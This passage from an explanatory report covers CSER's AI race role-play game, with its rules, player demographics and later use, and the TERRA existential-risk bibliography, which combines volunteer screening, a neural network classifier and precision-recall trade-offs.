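The rules also favoured coordination on a single safe system, whatever the players were like. When several teams built radically transformative AI on the last turn, each rolled separately to find out whether its system was safe, and one failure was enough to spoil the ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 80% with one system, 64% with two and only 51% with three. The real world may well work this way, but the games can't show that it does.

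In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. This result is harder to attribute to the rules. Many of these players knew about the dangers and had spent the game talking about them. Some groups did agree to pause at an earlier stage, often with good results, so stopping seems to be harder when a team is close to deployment. Even so, players near the end of a four-hour game want to see what happens, and a wrong decision in the game harms no one.

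The players were not typical of the people they represented. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or AI governance or were training to do so, and five took place at effective altruism conferences. Most players came from Europe or North America and felt less comfortable playing Chinese leaders. The finding that China was at least as careful about safety as the United States therefore reflects how Western players imagine China.

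The team could run a better test without much difficulty by changing one rule, such as the separate safety rolls, in half of a new set of games. Judges who did not know which version each group had played could assess the records, and the team could then see which patterns appeared in both versions. The team also planned a separate study of the game's effect on players, using surveys and interviews.

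### Fast progress and later use

In 2019 the game's designers made AI advance faster than their own median estimates, partly to make players take rapid progress seriously. By 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues found, "to our chagrin", that this faster timeline had been surprisingly accurate. It looks even more accurate in late 2026. Companies in the game often pursue projects that speed up their own AI research, and real companies now do the same.

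The designers were less successful at anticipating which companies would matter. They gave the main roles to giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treated start-ups as occasional shocks, but smaller firms later produced much of the most important work. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, players could run OpenAI or DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

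The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has managed the game since 2022. The team has made five versions for different audiences, including a board game and a free-form version for large groups. Its clients have included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, and 22 of the 43 games were paid work.

CSER especially hoped to reach government policy teams. But the preprint *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) has no category for governments in its list of games, though it labels three clients only as "other". In 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted to take the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration, to persuade them that developing AI responsibly would need some coordination.

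## The bibliography built by volunteers and machine learning

Like the role-play game, CSER's bibliography, TERRA, dates from 2017. Gorm Shackelford, a research associate at the centre, led the project. On 25 October 2017 the centre asked for volunteers to sort 8,590 papers by whether they were relevant to existential risk, according to CSER's *Contribute to an existential risk bibliography* (2017). That November, the volunteers began receiving monthly emails about new publications.

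In 2019, CSER began posting public monthly updates on its website. The project's home page, CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, dates the first one to June, but the earliest in the archive, CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021*, is from July. On 26 December, the journal *Futures* published the main paper about the project online. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, reported results only up to 31 August 2018. Later work cites it as a 2020 paper because the journal issue came out that year.

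### Too much to read

Research relevant to existential risk comes from AI, biosecurity, climate science, ecology, philosophy and other fields, and no one person can read it all. In medicine, the usual solution is a systematic review, which gathers all the evidence on a question using a stated search method and rules for inclusion. This makes it harder for reviewers to pick the papers they like, and lets others repeat the work. But someone first has to read the title and abstract of everything the search finds, and most of it is usually irrelevant.

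Two ways to reduce this work already existed. Shackelford and colleagues cited a review that found software could cut the human workload by 30% to 70% by predicting relevance from a paper's text. In a separate test, dividing the reading among a crowd had cut its cost by 88%. TERRA combined both methods with an idea from conservation science: searching once for a whole subject and keeping the results, so that people with narrower questions later don't have to start again.

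Other bibliographies of existential risk existed, but their compilers had not clearly stated how they searched or what they counted as relevant. A reader who found a paper missing could not tell whether the compilers had rejected it or never seen it. As CSER's *About* points out, search engines have a similar problem, because their methods are secret and different users may get different results.

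### From search to bibliography

The team started with the keywords behind an older list, the Global Challenges Bibliography, and used them to search Scopus, a large database of mainly journal articles. They checked which papers on the older list the search had missed and added keywords to catch them. The final search looks for 29 words and phrases in titles, abstracts and keywords, including "human extinction", "doomsday" and "end of the world". It also looks for eight of them in reference lists, which catches papers that cite work on existential risk without using the term prominently.

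A search this wide also finds many papers that only share a phrase with the subject. CSER's *All publications*, for example, includes an astrophysics paper on the "global collapse" of dense clouds of gas.

The inclusion rules, which CSER publishes on the project's website, are much narrower than the search. A paper has to be explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of an existential or global catastrophic risk, as TERRA defines it. For example, a paper on the probability of an asteroid impact that could kill everyone belongs in the bibliography, but one on the geological evidence of a past impact does not. A paper on insurance counts only if it deals with loss of life in a global catastrophe, not just financial losses. Philosophical work on the value of future lives counts, but studies of novels, art and religion do not.

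The website shows volunteers titles and abstracts in random order, and they apply these rules to each paper. They also tag each relevant paper with the risks it discusses, choosing from ten kinds. The team had identified fifteen but left out five, including alien intelligence and a collective decision to stop having children.

CSER recruited the volunteers through social media, its website and a workshop at a Cambridge conference in April 2018. Anyone could join, and anyone who assessed at least 500 publications by the end of August could become a co-author, which helps to explain why the paper has 24. Nineteen people reached 500. Eight of them worked at CSER, including Catherine Rhodes and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

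The team used the volunteers' labels to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. They left out papers without abstracts and randomly split the rest into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%). The network takes the first 200 words of an abstract, about the average length of the abstracts, and converts each word into a list of numbers based on its relationship to the other words. It uses these numbers to calculate the probability that the paper is relevant. The team then compared the network's predictions for the test set, which it had not been trained on, with the volunteers' labels.

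Each month the system repeats the Scopus search, and the network scores the new papers. Volunteers receive a list of those it predicts to be relevant. A paper enters the bibliography only after at least one person has assessed it. The updates on the website contain a selection of the papers the network finds. The July 2019 update (CSER, 2019) included a paper arguing that a plan to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives could make nuclear war more likely.

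### Where the volunteers disagreed

By 31 August 2018 the database held 12,635 publications. Between them, 51 people had assessed 10,001 of these (79%), and at least one person had marked 2,313 of those assessed (23%) as relevant.

Shackelford and colleagues measured agreement on the 5,961 publications that at least two people had assessed. A publication scored 100% if everyone gave the same answer and 50% if they split evenly. The average was 87%, but it was only 56%, close to an even split, for the 1,722 publications that at least one person had marked as relevant.

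The two figures are consistent because most of the papers were easy to reject. Everyone agreed that the other 4,239 were irrelevant, so those all scored 100%, and averaging them with the 1,722 at 56% gives 87%. The volunteers could recognise a paper on gas clouds as irrelevant but often disagreed about papers closer to the subject. Shackelford and colleagues concluded that the literature on existential risk is hard to define, which is reasonable for a field that is new and very broad.

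However, neither figure allows for agreement by chance. If two people labelled every paper at random and each marked 16% as relevant, their agreement by the same measure would average about 87% overall and 54% on papers that at least one of them had marked as relevant. These are almost the same as the real figures. The 628 papers that at least two people marked as relevant are better evidence that the volunteers shared some idea of the field. They make up 11% of the 5,961 papers, whereas two people labelling at random would both mark fewer than 3% as relevant. Some papers had more than two assessors, which accounts for part of the difference but probably not all of it.

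Agreement also depended on the kind of risk. It was highest for biotechnology, at 74%, and significantly above average for AI, climate change, natural pandemics and cosmic disasters. It was no better than average for war and terrorism, ecosystem failure, geological disasters and failures of technological systems. Shackelford and colleagues suggested that people may see some risks as more typical of the field than others, and warned against neglecting the less typical ones. They also pointed out that the volunteers were not a random sample. CSER's staff did much of the assessing, and biotechnology and AI were two of the centre's main subjects, so its staff may have been used to thinking about them in the same way.

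The number of papers the search found rose overall between 1978 and 2017, though it apparently climbed fast after 2000 and dropped fast after 2010. Shackelford and colleagues called the growth exponential, but they fitted a quadratic curve, which rises more slowly in the long run. The share of papers marked as relevant fell over the whole period, so people had to read more papers to find each relevant one.

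### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier such as TERRA's network works. Precision is the share of the publications it marks as relevant that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant publications that it finds. For TERRA, "relevant" can only mean that people judged a publication relevant, and those people often disagreed.

There is a trade-off between the two. The network gives each paper a probability, and someone has to choose how high it must be for the paper to count as relevant. A low threshold catches nearly all the relevant papers along with many irrelevant ones. A high threshold produces a cleaner list but misses more. The team offered three versions with different thresholds and applied them to the 2,758 publications that nobody had assessed by 28 August 2018:

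| Version | Papers kept | Recall | Precision | Estimated relevant papers kept | Implied total of relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 1,258 | 96% | 24% | 305 | 318 |
| Medium recall | 696 | 75% | 33% | 233 | 309 |
| Low recall | 243 | 50% | 50% | 122 | 244 |

With the high-recall version, people would need to read only 46% of the papers and would miss about 4% of the relevant ones. About three in four of the papers they read would be irrelevant. The low-recall version would cut the reading to 9% of the papers but miss half of the relevant ones. That may be fine for someone who wants a few interesting papers, but not for a systematic review.

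Reading more papers brings diminishing returns. The medium-recall version adds 453 papers to the low-recall version, about one in four of them relevant. The high-recall version adds another 562, about one in eight of them relevant, which is only slightly better than picking at random from all the unassessed papers. The high-recall version is therefore useful mainly because it spares people from reading the remaining 1,500 papers, only about 13 of which would be relevant. Even this saves less time than it seems to, because people can reject many irrelevant papers at a glance.

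Shackelford and colleagues estimated that 303 of the 2,758 papers were relevant. At least two people had marked 11% of the assessed papers as relevant, and the team assumed that the same share applied to the unassessed ones. Without rounding, the share is 10.5%, which gives 291.

The last column of the table provides another check on the estimate of 303. If a version finds 305 relevant papers and these are 96% of the total, the total must be about 318. The same calculation gives 309 for the medium-recall version and 244 for the low-recall one. These totals should match because they describe the same set of papers, so the estimate of 303 is only rough. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the recall and precision figures come from the test set, and the unassessed papers may have been different.

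The definition of "relevant" makes a larger difference. The estimate of 303 counts only papers that two people marked as relevant, but the downloadable bibliography includes every paper that at least one person did. Under that looser definition, 23% of assessed papers were relevant, which would mean about 630 relevant papers among those unassessed.

Shackelford and colleagues thought the network worked well for recommending papers and might replace human screening in reviews where missing a few was acceptable. They thought it would be most useful in quick reviews, where speed matters more than completeness. They expected machine learning to matter less if enough volunteers shared the reading over many years, unless precision and recall both improved.

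### What the bibliography misses

The 96% recall applies only to papers that the Scopus search found. The network cannot find a work that is missing from Scopus or doesn't match the keywords. The team used Scopus alone because it was the only database they could search automatically. Scopus covers few books, and it lacked *Our Final Century* by Martin Rees, a founder of CSER.

Much of the field's writing also appears outside journals. Sundaram and Mani (2025) noted in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations and the International Science Council, that many researchers publish reports through think tanks, post on online forums or share Google documents, which standard searches miss. Their search of Scopus for the exact phrase "existential risk" found only 455 publications up to 2024. TERRA's volunteers had marked five times that number as relevant by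 2018, which shows how much the apparent size of the field depends on the keywords and rules used to count it.

The volunteers were self-selected and varied in expertise. By August 2018, 21% of the database was still unassessed, and many of the other papers had been assessed by only one person. The team had asked volunteers to skip papers they were unsure about and to include borderline ones, which reduced the risk of missing relevant ones. In later guidance on the tool, CSER reported that this policy could sometimes make people too permissive, especially at first. Its staff clarified the rules and removed some of the irrelevant papers by hand.

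Because of these gaps, Shackelford and colleagues advised using TERRA alongside other bibliographies, such as the Global Challenges Bibliography. This is good advice, but that list stops at 2013, so it cannot fill gaps in more recent work.

### The proposed Doomsday Database

The team hoped that TERRA would lead to a much more ambitious "Doomsday Database" of all the available evidence on how likely each kind of risk is and how much damage it would do. Researchers would extract the figures from the literature, and governments could use them to decide which risks to tackle first. Governments could also tackle some risks together, such as those that threaten the food supply. The model for the database was Conservation Evidence, a project that collects studies of how well conservation measures work.

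Shackelford and colleagues admitted that it was "difficult to see" how to get from a bibliography to such a database, and there is no sign that anyone has built one. The amount of reading is one difficulty, and the lack of experiments is another. A conservationist can put up nest boxes in some woods and not in others, then count the birds. Nobody can run a comparable test of human extinction, so many of the figures in a Doomsday Database would be expert guesses or the results of models that nobody can check. CSER's own comparison of methods for estimating these probabilities had found that researchers often go on citing poor figures. Listing guesses and model results side by side could make them look more comparable than they are, unless the database also graded the method behind each figure.

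### Use since 2019

Kemp, Haydn Belfield, Ellen Quigley and others used TERRA for "Financing Our Final Hour", a chapter in CSER's anthology, according to a note in the 2024 reprint of Shackelford and colleagues' paper. The project's website has a concept map of the papers in the database as of March 2020.

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) checked their results against TERRA in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They found that publications mentioning existential or global catastrophic risk had grown from about 10 a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Their count included some irrelevant papers, but the papers TERRA's volunteers had marked as relevant showed the same overall trend. Jehn and colleagues took their main data from OpenAlex, a free catalogue, and wrote that TERRA and other earlier efforts could not show in any depth how the field's research communities differed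 or changed. Two of TERRA's authors, Kemp and Lalitha Sundaram, worked on the study.

The archive of monthly updates contains 17 issues up to January 2021, with 128 publications. The searches continued after that, since CSER's list of all publications includes papers from 2024. Some of the listed papers have no obvious connection to existential risk, such as one on using neural networks to analyse the condition of leaves. In late 2025 CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment* still described the predictions as monthly, but it is unclear whether anyone was updating the database in 2026.

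The neural network is now old technology. CSER acknowledged some evidence that large language models could improve precision and recall, but thought it might be too soon to adopt them. That caution is hard to justify in late 2026, when CSER could cheaply test a current model on the thousands of abstracts that volunteers have already labelled. Even with a better model, someone would still have to decide what counts as relevant when the volunteers disagree.
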